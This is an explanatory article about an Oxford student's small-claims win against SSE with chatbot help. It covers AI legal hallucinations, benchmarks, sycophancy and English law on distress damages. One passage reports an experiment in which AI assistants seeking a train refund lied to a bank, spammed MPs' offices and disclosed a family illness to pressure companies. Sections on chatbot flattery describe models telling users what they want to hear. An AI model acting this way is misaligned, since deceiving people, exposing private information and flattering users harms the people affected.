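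AI probably helped more with this document than with the other three. A model that already had the case papers could compare them with SSE's new evidence, list the conflicting statements and find the pages Hopkins could use to answer them. A person would still have had to check the result and decide which points deserved a reply. Hopkins's new bundle was presumably late too, so he needed the court to accept it, but a judge who had let in SSE's late evidence could hardly refuse his reply to it. "AI was the difference between coping and not," Hopkins told Rose. That is most plausible for this document, because a claimant working alone would have had to reread everything overnight. Neither press report covers how late SSE was or what its new evidence contained.

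The cross-examination plan, a list of questions for the other side's witness, came last. A good plan uses short yes-or-no questions, each tied to a page of the bundle, that leave the witness with only one sensible answer to the final question. On the letter before action, for example, Hopkins could have asked whether the email on a given page came from SSE, whether it replied to a letter from him, and whether SSE must therefore have received that letter.

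A chatbot can draft such questions quickly and play the witness for practice. But real witnesses may answer a different question or give an unexpected explanation, so the questioner has to listen, adapt and know when to stop. Hopkins warned that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot's cross-examination plan could therefore assume answers that are far too helpful.

Hopkins may not have needed his cross-examination plan. It was useful only if SSE brought a witness, because a party cannot cross-examine the other side's barrister. There is no mention of a witness in the coverage. The judge could also have limited the questions or asked them himself.

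Future claimants may get fewer chances to cross-examine anyone. A judge can decide a small claim on the papers alone only if all the parties agree. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2026) consulted until 22 June on letting judges do so without the parties' consent, after what it called a successful pilot. Under the draft in the Ministry of Justice consultation, a party could object up to seven days before the decision, and the judge would then have to reconsider but could still decide without a hearing. The October update did not change the small claims practice direction, so the proposal does not seem to have taken effect then. If it does take effect, some cases will be decided entirely on written documents. That would favour claimants who use AI well, and would give judges less chance to find out in person whether claimants understand what they have filed.

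### Which model did what

Hopkins used at least three models. He started with an old version of ChatGPT, which he says hallucinated much more than later ones and was poor at checking legislation and case law. Later he used ChatGPT 5.5 to collect the evidence, and Claude Fable, which he called "great". He associates Fable with the final preparation, about three weeks before the hearing, when it found case law that would have led him to frame the claim differently.

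Hopkins divided the work sensibly. He used one model to sort documents he already had, where he could check its work against the originals, and the other when the court documents needed legal research. But he did not test both on the same task, so his preference for Fable is a user's impression. His comparison with the old ChatGPT is also partly between an early model and a much later one.

The models also improved as the case went on, so Hopkins had the least reliable one when he was deciding what to claim and the best one when the claim was hard to change. Good research in the last weeks could strengthen his arguments and help him spot weak ones, but he could not easily add a new claim.

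Rose's article does not specify which subscriptions he had or what he paid for them. According to the University of Oxford's *Generative AI at Oxford*, the university has offered all its students a free ChatGPT Edu licence since September 2025, so he may have had free access to one of his tools. There is no evidence that he used that licence for the case.

### At the hearing

Hopkins presented the case himself. The rules allow a party to speak for himself or to send a lawyer or another person, so a chatbot could not have spoken for him. He could have consulted one on a laptop during the hearing, but neither press report suggests that he did.

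Hopkins was both the advocate and the main witness for his claim at the hearing. As the advocate, he had to explain the claim, find the right pages and respond to SSE's barrister. As a witness, he could be questioned by the barrister about the meter, the bills and what he had told SSE. AI can help with advocacy because much of it can be prepared. His evidence depended on his knowledge of what had happened, and he had lived with the dispute since 2023. A claimant who has only skimmed the documents a chatbot wrote for him can get into trouble when a judge asks what a paragraph means or where a figure comes from. Hopkins had spent long enough on the papers to avoid that.

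There is no public account of how well Hopkins argued. He won on nearly everything, but the facts favoured him, and a claimant with strong evidence can win even if he argues awkwardly. SSE had billed a household for a disconnected meter, and its own emails contradicted its defence. A barrister can test a witness or challenge the size of an award, but has few arguments against evidence like this.

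### How far "no legal training" describes him

The description of Hopkins as an Oxford student with no legal training is accurate but incomplete. His CV on the University of Oxford website lists his postgraduate studies and five A-levels, all at the top grade and in science, mathematics or computing, but no undergraduate degree.

But his working life was useful preparation for this kind of case. He had run a company and led a team, so formal correspondence and disputes over detail were probably not new to him, and he still worked part-time as a software engineer. His doctoral research is on interpretable machine learning, models whose results people can explain and check, so he would already have known that a confident output can be wrong. His University of Oxford computer science profile also lists an interest in knowledge representation. That field studies how to organise facts so that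 a computer can reason with them, which is similar to matching allegations to evidence.

Hopkins had taught himself difficult subjects before. He had no first degree, but he persuaded the university to try him on two modules of his master's course before admitting him in full. Someone with that history is more likely than most to believe he can learn court procedure from the rules and a chatbot.

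Hopkins had no legal training, but other people without it would not necessarily do as well with the same software. Someone who had thrown away the bills, disliked long documents or trusted whatever the chatbot wrote would have had a much harder time. His advantages helped him most with the bundles, which mostly needed organising and checking, and least in deciding what the law would allow him to claim. The only part of the claim he is known to have lost, the £250 for his credit score, failed on that kind of legal question. A lawyer might well have told him at the start to leave it out or find proof of a loss.

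## How reliable chatbots are on points of law

Hopkins thinks consumers should use AI for their claims, but he told Rose that they should check every reference and case a chatbot quotes, and remember that it tends to tell users what they want to hear, which he called "dangerous". The evidence supports both warnings, though it is stronger on references because anyone can look up a false citation. Flattery is harder to measure, and nobody seems to have measured it in small claims.

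### How a language model invents a case

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. In legal work, the best-known kind is a citation to a court case that does not exist.

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, often part of a word. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next piece is, given the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. It derives these probabilities from a huge amount of text, including judgments, textbooks and articles about law. Models thoroughly learn the strict pattern of English case citations, which have two names separated by a "v", a year in square brackets, an abbreviation for the court and a number. Where a legal argument would normally cite a case, the most likely continuation is something that looks like a citation, even if no suitable case exists.

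When a model writes a citation by predicting the most likely next words, without looking the case up, it usually gets famous cases right because their names and numbers appear together in thousands of documents. A minor case may appear in only a handful, so the model may get the name right and the rest wrong, or mix two cases together. The number is especially hard to predict because it has no connection with the facts of the case. Training can also encourage guessing, because a model that gets marks for right answers and none for "I don't know" scores better if it always answers.

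In a 2024 test by the Australian law firm Allens, Anthropic's Claude 2 cited a case that did not exist. Linklaters' *Allens AI Australian law benchmark* explains that the citation closely resembled a real English case, Navitaire Inc v EasyJet Airline Co [2004] EWHC 1725 (Ch). The model had replaced easyJet with the Australian budget airline Jetstar, and the abbreviation for the English High Court with one for an Australian court. Each change made the citation more plausible in an answer about Australian law. The real case was about copyright in software and had no obvious bearing on the question.

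### What changes when the model searches

Most chatbots can now search the web, and the AI research tools that publishers sell to lawyers search databases of judgments and legislation. In both cases, the software turns the question into a search and gives the model passages from the documents it finds to use in its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then copy a citation from a document, which is much more reliable than reconstructing one from its training, and the user usually gets a link to the source.

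But the search may miss the right case, or find one from another country or one that a higher court has since overruled. The model can also misread what the search finds. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford University study, tested several of these legal research tools, including one in the legal database Westlaw. The tools hallucinated in at least one query in six, according to *AI on Trial*, a summary by the university's AI institute. An earlier study by the same group found hallucination rates of 58% to 82% for general chatbots on legal questions. The two studies used different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much searching helps. The models in both are also several generations old.

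A search can find only what someone has put online. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Goodman, who wrote about legal AI for the Law Society Gazette in 2026, that a model may not have access to all the relevant case law, and that users can't tell what is missing unless they go to the original sources. This particularly affects small claims, because the courts publish few county court decisions. If another district judge had already ruled on a bill for a disconnected meter, Hopkins's chatbots probably couldn't have found the ruling.

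Some law firms deal with unreliable legal answers by restricting the chatbot. Addleshaw Goddard's in-house chatbot has no connection to the main legal databases, so when a lawyer asks it a legal question, it replies that it lacks the information and links to sources the lawyer can check. A consumer chatbot normally tries to answer the question.

### Why a real case can be the bigger problem

A user can catch an invented case in about a minute by typing the citation into a free database, which will return either nothing or a different case. This check doesn't catch a real case that the chatbot has described wrongly, because the name, court and year are all correct. Finding that mistake requires reading and understanding the judgment.

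Both people and software can easily misread a judgment. A judge often sets out one side's argument at length before rejecting it, so a search can return a clear statement of law that the court did not accept. In an appeal, the statement may come from a judge who disagreed with the other two. The court may also have decided only a preliminary question, or made a general remark that did not affect the result and does not bind later courts. A summary can therefore quote the judgment accurately and still be wrong about what the court decided.

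Goodman quotes David Howorth of the contract software company Avvoka, who made a similar point about drafting. Howorth considers invented citations the most obvious AI errors because the source either exists or doesn't. He worries more about a plausible clause that is wrong for the job. In court, at least an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes, and SSE's barrister could have checked Hopkins's authorities, though this protects the judge from error more than it protects the litigant from embarrassment.

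The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. By 9 June 2026 it contained 1,598 cases, including 1,115 from the United States and 59 from the UK. Most involved invented case law. The database probably understates how often AI misdescribes real cases. Courts are much less likely to notice those errors, and much less likely to blame AI for them, because lawyers also misread judgments without it.

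### Tests on English law

The most useful test on English law is Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, though it is already old. The London law firm published it in February 2025, after testing two models on 50 questions from ten areas of practice. The questions were hard, but a specialist solicitor two years after qualifying should be able to answer them. Senior lawyers marked each answer out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity.

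When Linklaters tested four models on English law in October 2023, the best, Google's Bard, scored only 4.4, and some of the citations were fictitious. OpenAI's o1 later scored 6.4 on the test and Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0. Most of the improvement came from better substance and more accurate citations. Hopkins also found that an old version of ChatGPT hallucinated much more than its successors. Linklaters still advised against using either of the newer models for English legal advice without expert supervision.

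The models were better at summarising well-known law than at applying it to facts, according to the Law Society Gazette. That is a serious weakness for litigants, who need to know how the law applies to their own disputes. Hopkins could not have learned from a good summary of compensation law whether a lower credit score, with no proven loss, gave him a claim.

Linklaters said it would repeat the test on later models, but it does not seem to have published a third edition. Fast Data Science's *How good are the best large language models in 2026?* (2026) reports a smaller, more recent test, in which the consultancy gave models an insolvency law exam. The best model scored close to 80% when given the relevant legislation and case law. This suggests considerable progress since o1, but the exam was short, covered one specialised subject and was marked differently from the Linklaters test.

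### Comparisons with lawyers

AI tools have outscored a group of practising lawyers at legal research. For *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, the American testing company Vals AI put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

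The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the specialist products. It scored six points lower on average for its sources, which suggests that a legal database helps more with finding good authorities than with getting the answer right. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, especially where the answer depended on context or judgment.

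The comparison was somewhat generous to the AI. Lawyers tend to write short answers, and Vals AI acknowledges that this probably lost them marks for points they left out. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participating vendor was a customer of Vals AI. But the test did not allow follow-up questions, which would probably have helped the chatbots.

An accuracy of 80% is less reassuring when an argument depends on several points. If a skeleton argument makes five legal points, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This is a rough illustration, because a test score is not exactly a probability and mistakes tend to cluster, but it shows how a tool can outscore lawyers on average and still put an error in most of the documents it helps to write.

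Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking, which compares models on a wide range of legal reasoning tasks, gives more recent results. On 1 October 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Hopkins praised Claude Fable without giving a version number. The ranking supports his opinion, though the lead is far too small to matter to a user. The top models did worse on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, which has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law. Fable 5.1 led that ranking at the end of October with 75.44%.

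### Tests on everyday questions

Unlike lawyers, most people asking a legal question leave out important facts, mention irrelevant ones and may not know what their problem is called. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, question whether the usual legal benchmarks can show that AI helps people without lawyers. Many of these benchmarks use tidy questions in which someone has already turned the problem into a legal one, and that is often the hardest step for a litigant.

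In September 2025, the consumer group Which? put 40 everyday questions on money, law, health, and consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, and its experts marked the 228 answers. Perplexity scored 71%, Google's AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Microsoft's Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. These overall scores also cover clarity and whether the answers carried proper warnings, so they do not show how often each tool got the law wrong. One in eight people in an accompanying survey said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice.

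The AI tools made legal mistakes on practical questions. When asked about broadband that was slower than promised, Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI both said a customer could leave any contract without a penalty, but this applies only to providers that have signed a voluntary code. Gemini advised withholding payment from a builder who does a bad job. Which? advises against this because it can lead to deadlock or put the customer in breach of contract. Both answers sound like common sense, so a user would have had little reason to doubt them.

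Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the tools also often missed differences between the nations of the UK. This could easily affect someone with a small claim, because Scotland's equivalent, simple procedure, is limited to claims of up to £5,000, half the usual limit in England and Wales.

The latest Which? test, from July 2026, covered personal finance, not law, and put only 15 questions to the free versions of five tools. Gemini scored highest, at 68%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 60%. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist, and several tools gave American information unless the question mentioned the UK. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given different answers when OpenAI tested it with web search switched on. Both objections are reasonable, but many consumers use the free version with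 its default settings.

In November 2026 Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published a test that more closely resembles how a litigant uses a chatbot. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes 252 scenarios about ordinary civil legal problems in six US states. Another AI model played the person seeking help, and the 23 tested models could search the web and ask questions. They met 78% to 87% of the experts' criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% for directing the user to a suitable local service. None reached 80% overall, the level Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

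| Test | Law and questions | Best score | Best tool or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linklaters, February 2025 | English law, 50 | 6.4 out of 10 | OpenAI o1 |
| Vals AI, legal research, October 2025 | US law, 200 | 78% | Counsel Stack |
| Which?, September 2025 | UK everyday questions, 40, partly legal | 71% | Perplexity |
| Which?, July 2026 | UK personal finance, 15 | 68% | Gemini |
| Vals AI, immigration, October 2026 | US law, 262 | 75.44% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
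| EconoTimes on Vals AI and NextLadder, November 2026 | US state law, 252 scenarios | 76.37% | Qwen 3.8 Max |

The scores in the table are not comparable, since each test had its own questions and marking scheme. Newer models have replaced all the general chatbots in the 2025 tests. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude (December 2026)* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. All three came out after the October rankings. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 only on its top plans or for an extra charge, so a litigant with a free account will be using a weaker model.

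Researchers have also begun to test whether a model can detect when it needs more information. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of 19 models on 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. In some scenarios, the model should ask a question before answering. If a chatbot had asked Hopkins early on what the bad credit record had cost him, he might have left out the £250.

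### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Much of it comes from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. This makes chatbots more helpful and polite. But people often prefer an answer that agrees with them, especially on subjects they can't check, so agreement also earns a high score.

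In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

To measure sycophancy, researchers may ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes to match that opinion. They may also reply to a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and see whether the model changes it, or put a false statement in a question and see whether the model corrects it.

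Laughlin describes a small test where Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, although the real allowance for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on the full £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. In the Vals AI research test, one question accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction, and three of the four AI products noticed, as did the lawyers. So models can correct their users, but not reliably. When a model misses an error, it may be deferring to the user, or it may not know or notice that something is wrong, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

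Chatbots sometimes err against the user. In the Which? test, all the tools suggested that passengers could get compensation for a delayed flight only if the airline was at fault, which the experts thought too friendly to airlines. False confidence may be a more general problem. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI‘s ‘marked improvements’ on legal questions*, the models in the Linklaters test overstated their certainty in trying to give a clear answer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that a chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next. A litigant who gets a confident answer could therefore ask again in a new conversation, and look the point up if the answers differ.

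### What flattery does to a litigant

A litigant normally gives the chatbot only his own side. Even a neutral model would tend to overrate his case, and sycophancy makes this worse. The danger is greatest when the other side offers to settle. Suppose a £1,000 claim has a 50% chance of success. Leaving costs aside, it is worth £500 on average, so an offer of £700 is good. If a chatbot has convinced the claimant that his chance is 90%, he will value the claim at £900 and turn the offer down.

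Hopkins refused an offer higher than his eventual award, but there is no sign that flattery was the reason. He told Rose that the terms would have stopped him from discussing the case or disparaging SSE, which was a reason to refuse however good his chances were.

Hopkins's later experience with Claude Fable is harder to judge. He said that if he had used it from the start, he would probably have claimed around £5,000. That estimate could be flattering or a sound reading of the case law. The judge said he would have allowed more than £750, which gives the estimate some support but doesn't confirm it. The same research would also have led Hopkins to drop the credit-score claim, which he later lost, so the model was not simply encouraging him to ask for everything.

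Flattery can also make letters more aggressive. An angry customer who asks for a firm letter may get one that alleges fraud or threatens a claim he cannot bring. He then has to defend the letter in front of a judge, and a court can make even a small claims litigant pay costs if he behaves unreasonably. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, reports an extreme example from an experiment in which Vals AI asked six AI assistants to get a refund after the 28-day claim deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 50 messages to MPs' offices, Gemini lied to a bank, and one assistant revealed a family illness to five companies to put pressure on them. These assistants could send messages themselves, whereas Hopkins seems to have used his chatbots only to prepare documents. But a litigant who sends whatever a chatbot drafts also loses the chance to catch such problems before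 the message goes out.

A sensible precaution is to hide which side one is on. Hopkins could have opened a new conversation, pasted in both sides' documents and asked for the strongest arguments for SSE. A model that tends to agree with its user will then favour SSE, and its answer should include weaknesses in Hopkins's case that earlier answers played down. The new answer may exaggerate SSE's case, but a litigant can compare the two versions and check the points on which they differ.

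### The family disputes report

The most detailed recent warning about chatbot sycophancy in English courts concerns family cases. *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026) covers a November report written for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body, by Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service. Byrom wrote that chatbots are prone to "affirming users in their beliefs even where they are incorrect", which could turn "good-faith litigants into intransigent ones" and encourage domestic abusers and people who repeatedly bring hopeless cases.

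Byrom cites research showing that using such a tool even once can distort people's social judgment and make them less willing to repair a relationship. In experiments of this kind, people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that either takes their side or does not. Those whose chatbot takes their side report being more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

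These experiments concern personal quarrels, and Byrom's conclusion about litigants is a prediction based on them. The prediction is plausible for family courts, where separated parents usually need to deal with each other for years and a judge wants them to agree. The danger is probably smaller in a dispute like Hopkins's, because he had no relationship with SSE to protect and was right not to back down. But a customer who is wrong about part of a bill will still find it harder to settle if a chatbot keeps telling him he is right about all of it.

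According to Byrom, the regulation of legal services does not cover AI-assisted information before a case reaches court, so people who use general tools such as ChatGPT run risks "for which there is currently no redress". A client can complain about a negligent solicitor or sue them, but Hopkins would have had to bear the loss himself if bad advice from a chatbot had ruined his claim.

### The warnings at Pinsent Masons

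Developers often respond to these problems with warnings. Google told Which? that Gemini reminds users to double-check its answers and refers them to professionals on sensitive subjects such as law. A case involving the large law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that such reminders do little on their own.

In the first half of 2026, a junior lawyer at the firm prepared documents for the Insolvency and Companies Court in Cork v Smith using an AI tool the firm was piloting. Goodman reports that when Judge Mullen queried one of the citations, the lawyer replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate and potentially misleading. Unusually, the judge was able to read the transcript of the AI conversation, which showed that the tool had repeatedly reminded its user to check citations against authoritative legal sources.

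The lawyers responsible for the case did not know their colleague was using AI, and the judge criticised the firm for failing to supervise the work. Pinsent Masons apologised and referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Goodman blames governance rather than technology, since anyone who had looked up the original citations could have corrected them. That seems right about the firm, but the tool did produce the false material, and its reminders did not prevent the error.

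A user can't tell from a general reminder which citation is wrong, because it appears beside accurate answers as well as false ones. People who see it dozens of times also stop noticing it. Asking the chatbot to confirm its own citation is not much better, because it may produce another plausible paragraph supporting the mistake, as happened here. The lawyer in this case had legal training, senior colleagues and access to professional databases. A litigant in person usually has none of these, so he has to look up every case himself.

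### Checking one citation

Suppose a chatbot drafts this sentence for a customer in Hopkins's position: "In Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd [2009] EWCA Civ 46, the Court of Appeal held that British Gas had harassed a customer by demanding money she did not owe." The case would be an attractive authority for someone claiming for harassment. It is not known whether Hopkins used it.

The customer should first find the judgment without the chatbot's help. BAILII and the National Archives' Find Case Law both publish judgments from the higher courts online for free. A search for the citation on BAILII brings up a case with the right name, so the chatbot has not invented the case.

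In the citation, "EWCA Civ" stands for the civil division of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, 2009 is the year, and 46 is the number of the judgment in that year's series. The heading of the judgment confirms this and gives the date, 10 February 2009. A district judge has to follow the Court of Appeal, so the case would carry weight in a small claim.

The sentence is correct so far, and a hurried user might stop here, but the judgment shows that there had been no trial. Ms Ferguson had left British Gas for another supplier and said that the company kept sending her bills and threatening letters. She sued for harassment. British Gas asked the court to strike out her claim, which means to end it without a trial because it could not succeed. A judge refused, and the Court of Appeal dismissed British Gas's appeal.

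The chatbot's sentence is therefore wrong. On an application of this kind, the court assumes that the claimant's facts are true and asks only whether she has an arguable case. The Court of Appeal decided that Ms Ferguson had one, and it rejected British Gas's argument that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. It did not find that British Gas had harassed her. An accurate version would say that the court allowed a harassment claim over unjustified bills and threats to go ahead. That still helps the customer, but he would have to prove that the conduct in his own case was serious enough.

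Finally, he needs to know whether the case is still good law. He can search the same databases for later judgments that mention it, such as Roberts v Bank of Scotland (2013), in which the Court of Appeal upheld damages for a customer whose bank had phoned her hundreds of times. He should also look up the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 on the government's legislation website, which marks most amendments. Lawyers use subscription services that flag any later case that has overruled or doubted a decision, and a student may be able to use one through a university library. A litigant without access can ask at a public law library or an advice centre, or limit the skeleton argument to the few authorities he has had time to read.

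## What the judge ordered and why

Judge Walker made a declaration about the £1,091 debt, awarded Hopkins £750 for distress and inconvenience, dismissed his £250 credit-score claim, and gave a warning about further debt collection. The facts were strongly in Hopkins's favour, but the law was less favourable because English courts often refuse to compensate people for distress, and he apparently had not claimed under the Act that most clearly allows such compensation.

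### The findings about SSE and Hopkins

According to Rose, the judge wrote that SSE had put Hopkins through a "long and painful process" and "a rollercoaster ride and not a good one". These remarks have no legal effect by themselves. More importantly, the judge found as fact that SSE knew Hopkins was a household customer in a single property, and that he could not have done more to tell the company what had gone wrong.

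The finding about SSE's knowledge made it hard to treat the bills as an innocent mistake. The finding about Hopkins protected his damages, because SSE could not argue that he had done little to stop the problem. Defendants can often reduce an award by showing this, as a lender did in the Court of Appeal case *Halliday v Creation Consumer Finance Ltd (CCF)* (2013). Mark Halliday discovered a false debt on his credit file in May 2008 but did not write to complain until July. Lady Justice Arden took the delay into account when she assessed his distress, and remarked that a letter of protest does not take long to write.

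None of the four outcomes depended on the judge's impression that SSE was interested only in billing Hopkins. A company that bills the wrong person isn't entitled to the money, whether it acted out of indifference or greed.

### The declaration

Hopkins had refused to pay for the dead meter, so he had no money to reclaim. He needed a ruling that the debt did not exist. If the judge had awarded only compensation, SSE could have paid it and still recorded the £1,091 as owed.

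A declaration settles the question between the two parties. If SSE sued Hopkins for the same £1,091, he could produce the order and the court would dismiss the claim without hearing the evidence again. The same would apply to a company that bought the debt from SSE, because a buyer acquires only the seller's rights. Hopkins can also show the declaration to a credit reference agency if the debt is still on his credit file.

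But a declaration does not order anyone to do anything, so this one did not require SSE to close the account, correct the industry register or recall its debt collectors. As the press reports describe it, the declaration also covers only the sum SSE was demanding. If the account stayed open and SSE kept adding a daily standing charge, the next bill would be for a different amount. The judge's reasons would presumably rule out that bill too, but Hopkins might have to point this out to SSE or to another judge.

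### Distress in contract cases

Neither press report gives the legal basis of the £750, which both describe only as compensation for distress and inconvenience. English law has no general right to compensation for distress, so a claimant has to prove that the defendant committed a particular legal wrong for which the courts award it.

Breach of contract is one possible basis, but someone who breaks a contract is not normally liable for the other party's distress, frustration or anxiety. Lord Justice Bingham stated this rule in Watts v Morrow (1991), a case about a negligent house survey. He accepted that such feelings are foreseeable, and said the rule rests on policy. He gave two exceptions. Courts award damages where the very object of the contract was to provide pleasure, relaxation, peace of mind or freedom from molestation. They also compensate people for physical inconvenience and discomfort,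 and for any mental suffering directly related to it.

The leading case on the exceptions is *Farley v Skinner* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Graham Farley was thinking of buying a country house in Sussex, about 15 miles from Gatwick Airport, and specifically asked his surveyor to check for aircraft noise. The surveyor thought the noise was unlikely to be a serious problem. Farley bought the house and found that aircraft waiting to land circled a nearby navigation beacon, often while he was trying to enjoy his terrace in the early morning.

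The trial judge found that Farley had lost no money, because he had paid the market price for a house with that level of noise, but awarded him £10,000 for discomfort. The Court of Appeal overturned the award, and the House of Lords restored it. The Lords held that it was enough for checking noise to have been an important part of the contract with the surveyor, even if peace and quiet was not its only object.

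Lord Steyn's speech in the case lists earlier examples. A Scottish court compensated a bride whose photographer never turned up. English courts compensated a man for a disastrous holiday, and a woman whose solicitors had failed to stop a man from molesting her. In Ruxley v Forsyth (1995), the House of Lords left in place an award of £2,500 to a man whose swimming pool was 18 inches shallower at the deep end than he had ordered, although this did not reduce the pool's value.

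An ordinary electricity contract does not fit these exceptions well. People buy electricity for light and heat, and a wrong bill is not a physical discomfort. Hopkins would have had a better argument if SSE had cut off his supply and left him in a cold house. His best answer to the bill was that no contract covered the dead meter, but then SSE could not have broken one. He would have had to rely on a contract for the working supply, assuming SSE provided it.

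Lower courts have been more generous than the rule suggests. Lord Steyn concluded from a memorandum on county court awards that judges regularly gave damages for distress in contract cases, including disputes over wedding dresses, double glazing and hire purchase. He noted that the awards seemed modest and the courts did not always distinguish between the two exceptions. An award of £750 after three years of wrong bills would fit that pattern. But higher courts have also restated the general rule. Tromans, a district judge writing in the Law Society Gazette, contrasts Farley's case with Johnson v Gore Wood, in which a majority of the House of Lords kept to the rule.

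The judge could have relied on another basis, such as data protection law, which also allows compensation for distress. A modest award for breach of contract, of the kind Lord Steyn described, seems most likely, but only the full judgment could confirm this.

### Distress under the Protection from Harassment Act

A claimant who proves harassment does not need to fit within the contract exceptions. Section 3 of the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* expressly allows damages for anxiety and financial loss. The victim does not need a contract with the harasser. The Court of Appeal held in Jones v Ruth, summarised in New Law Journal's *Harassment* (2011), that the victim does not have to show that the harm was foreseeable.

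The hard part is proving that the conduct was serious enough. Harassment requires a course of conduct, which means at least two incidents, and the defendant must have known, or ought to have known, that it amounted to harassment. Because harassment is also a crime, Lord Nicholls said in a 2006 House of Lords case that the conduct must go beyond the unattractive or even unreasonable and become "oppressive and unacceptable". A civil claimant must prove the same conduct as a prosecutor, but only on the balance of probabilities.

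The £750 was probably not damages for harassment, since Hopkins later wished he had included harassment in his claim.

### Ferguson v British Gas

The Court of Appeal considered how these rules apply to an energy company in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009), when it let Lisa Ferguson's claim go ahead. She alleged that she changed supplier on 25 May 2006 and that, from 21 August until at least late January, British Gas sent her bills and threatened to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit rating agencies. She said she telephoned, sent many letters, complained to the energy watchdog and wrote twice to the company's chairman.

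She says British Gas confirmed in October that she had paid in full. A month later it sent her a new bill for £253.31. Hopkins says he likewise kept receiving demands after rulings that should have ended the matter.

British Gas argued that its conduct was not serious enough to be harassment, partly because Ferguson knew that the demands were unjustified. Lord Justice Jacob called that argument absurd, because victims of harassment almost always know that it is unjustified. He thought it strongly arguable that the conduct was oppressive and unacceptable. He also said that computer-generated letters could count as harassment, because people had programmed the computer and a real person had to read the threats. Ferguson had no way of knowing whether the same system would carry them out, and he wrote that it must have seemed to her like "a monster machine out of control".

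British Gas also argued that a large company could be liable only if somebody senior had directed the harassment, or if the claimant could identify the employee responsible. The judges did not finally decide this point because they had not heard full argument on it. But Lord Justice Jacob provisionally thought that Ferguson only had to show what had happened between her and the company. A court would then ask whether a reasonable person who knew all of it would consider it harassment. He doubted that a company could defend itself by pleading incompetence or by saying that one part of it did not know what another was doing.

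That reasoning could have mattered to Hopkins, because SSE's billing staff, complaints staff, lawyers and debt collectors may each have known only part of his story. Under Lord Justice Jacob's approach, a court would combine what they all knew, including every message in which Hopkins had explained the mistake. A litigation specialist quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Debt collection can be harassment* thought it important that Ferguson had told British Gas so many times that she disputed the debt. In Hopkins's case, the judge had already found that he could not have told SSE more.

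In some respects Hopkins's facts were stronger than Ferguson's. His dispute lasted about three years, while she received bills and threats for roughly five months. An independent ombudsman had decided in his favour before the debt collectors came, and a judge had heard the evidence and found that SSE knew the facts. Ferguson's allegations had not yet gone to trial.

The coverage of Hopkins's case leaves out much of what a court would need to know about harassment. It does not give the number of letters or calls, or describe their wording. Hopkins told Times Higher Education that he worried about debt collectors turning up, but the magazine does not report whether anyone threatened a visit, a court case or disconnection. These details matter because polite but mistaken bills, even over three years, would make a much weaker case than five months of threats.

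Ferguson's case also gives no figure for damages. She claimed £5,000 for distress and £5,000 for lost time and expenses, and intended to give much of any award to charity. British Gas settled after the appeal for an undisclosed sum.

### Roberts v Bank of Scotland

A claimant without a lawyer did win damages in Roberts v Bank of Scotland (2013). According to *Bank-bashing by the Court of Appeal*, a post on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs, the bank called Ms Roberts 547 times in just over a year because she had slightly exceeded her overdraft limits. She did not want to speak to call centre staff and repeatedly asked them to stop, but they told her the calls would continue. The county court awarded her £7,500 for harassment, and the bank appealed against both the finding and the amount.

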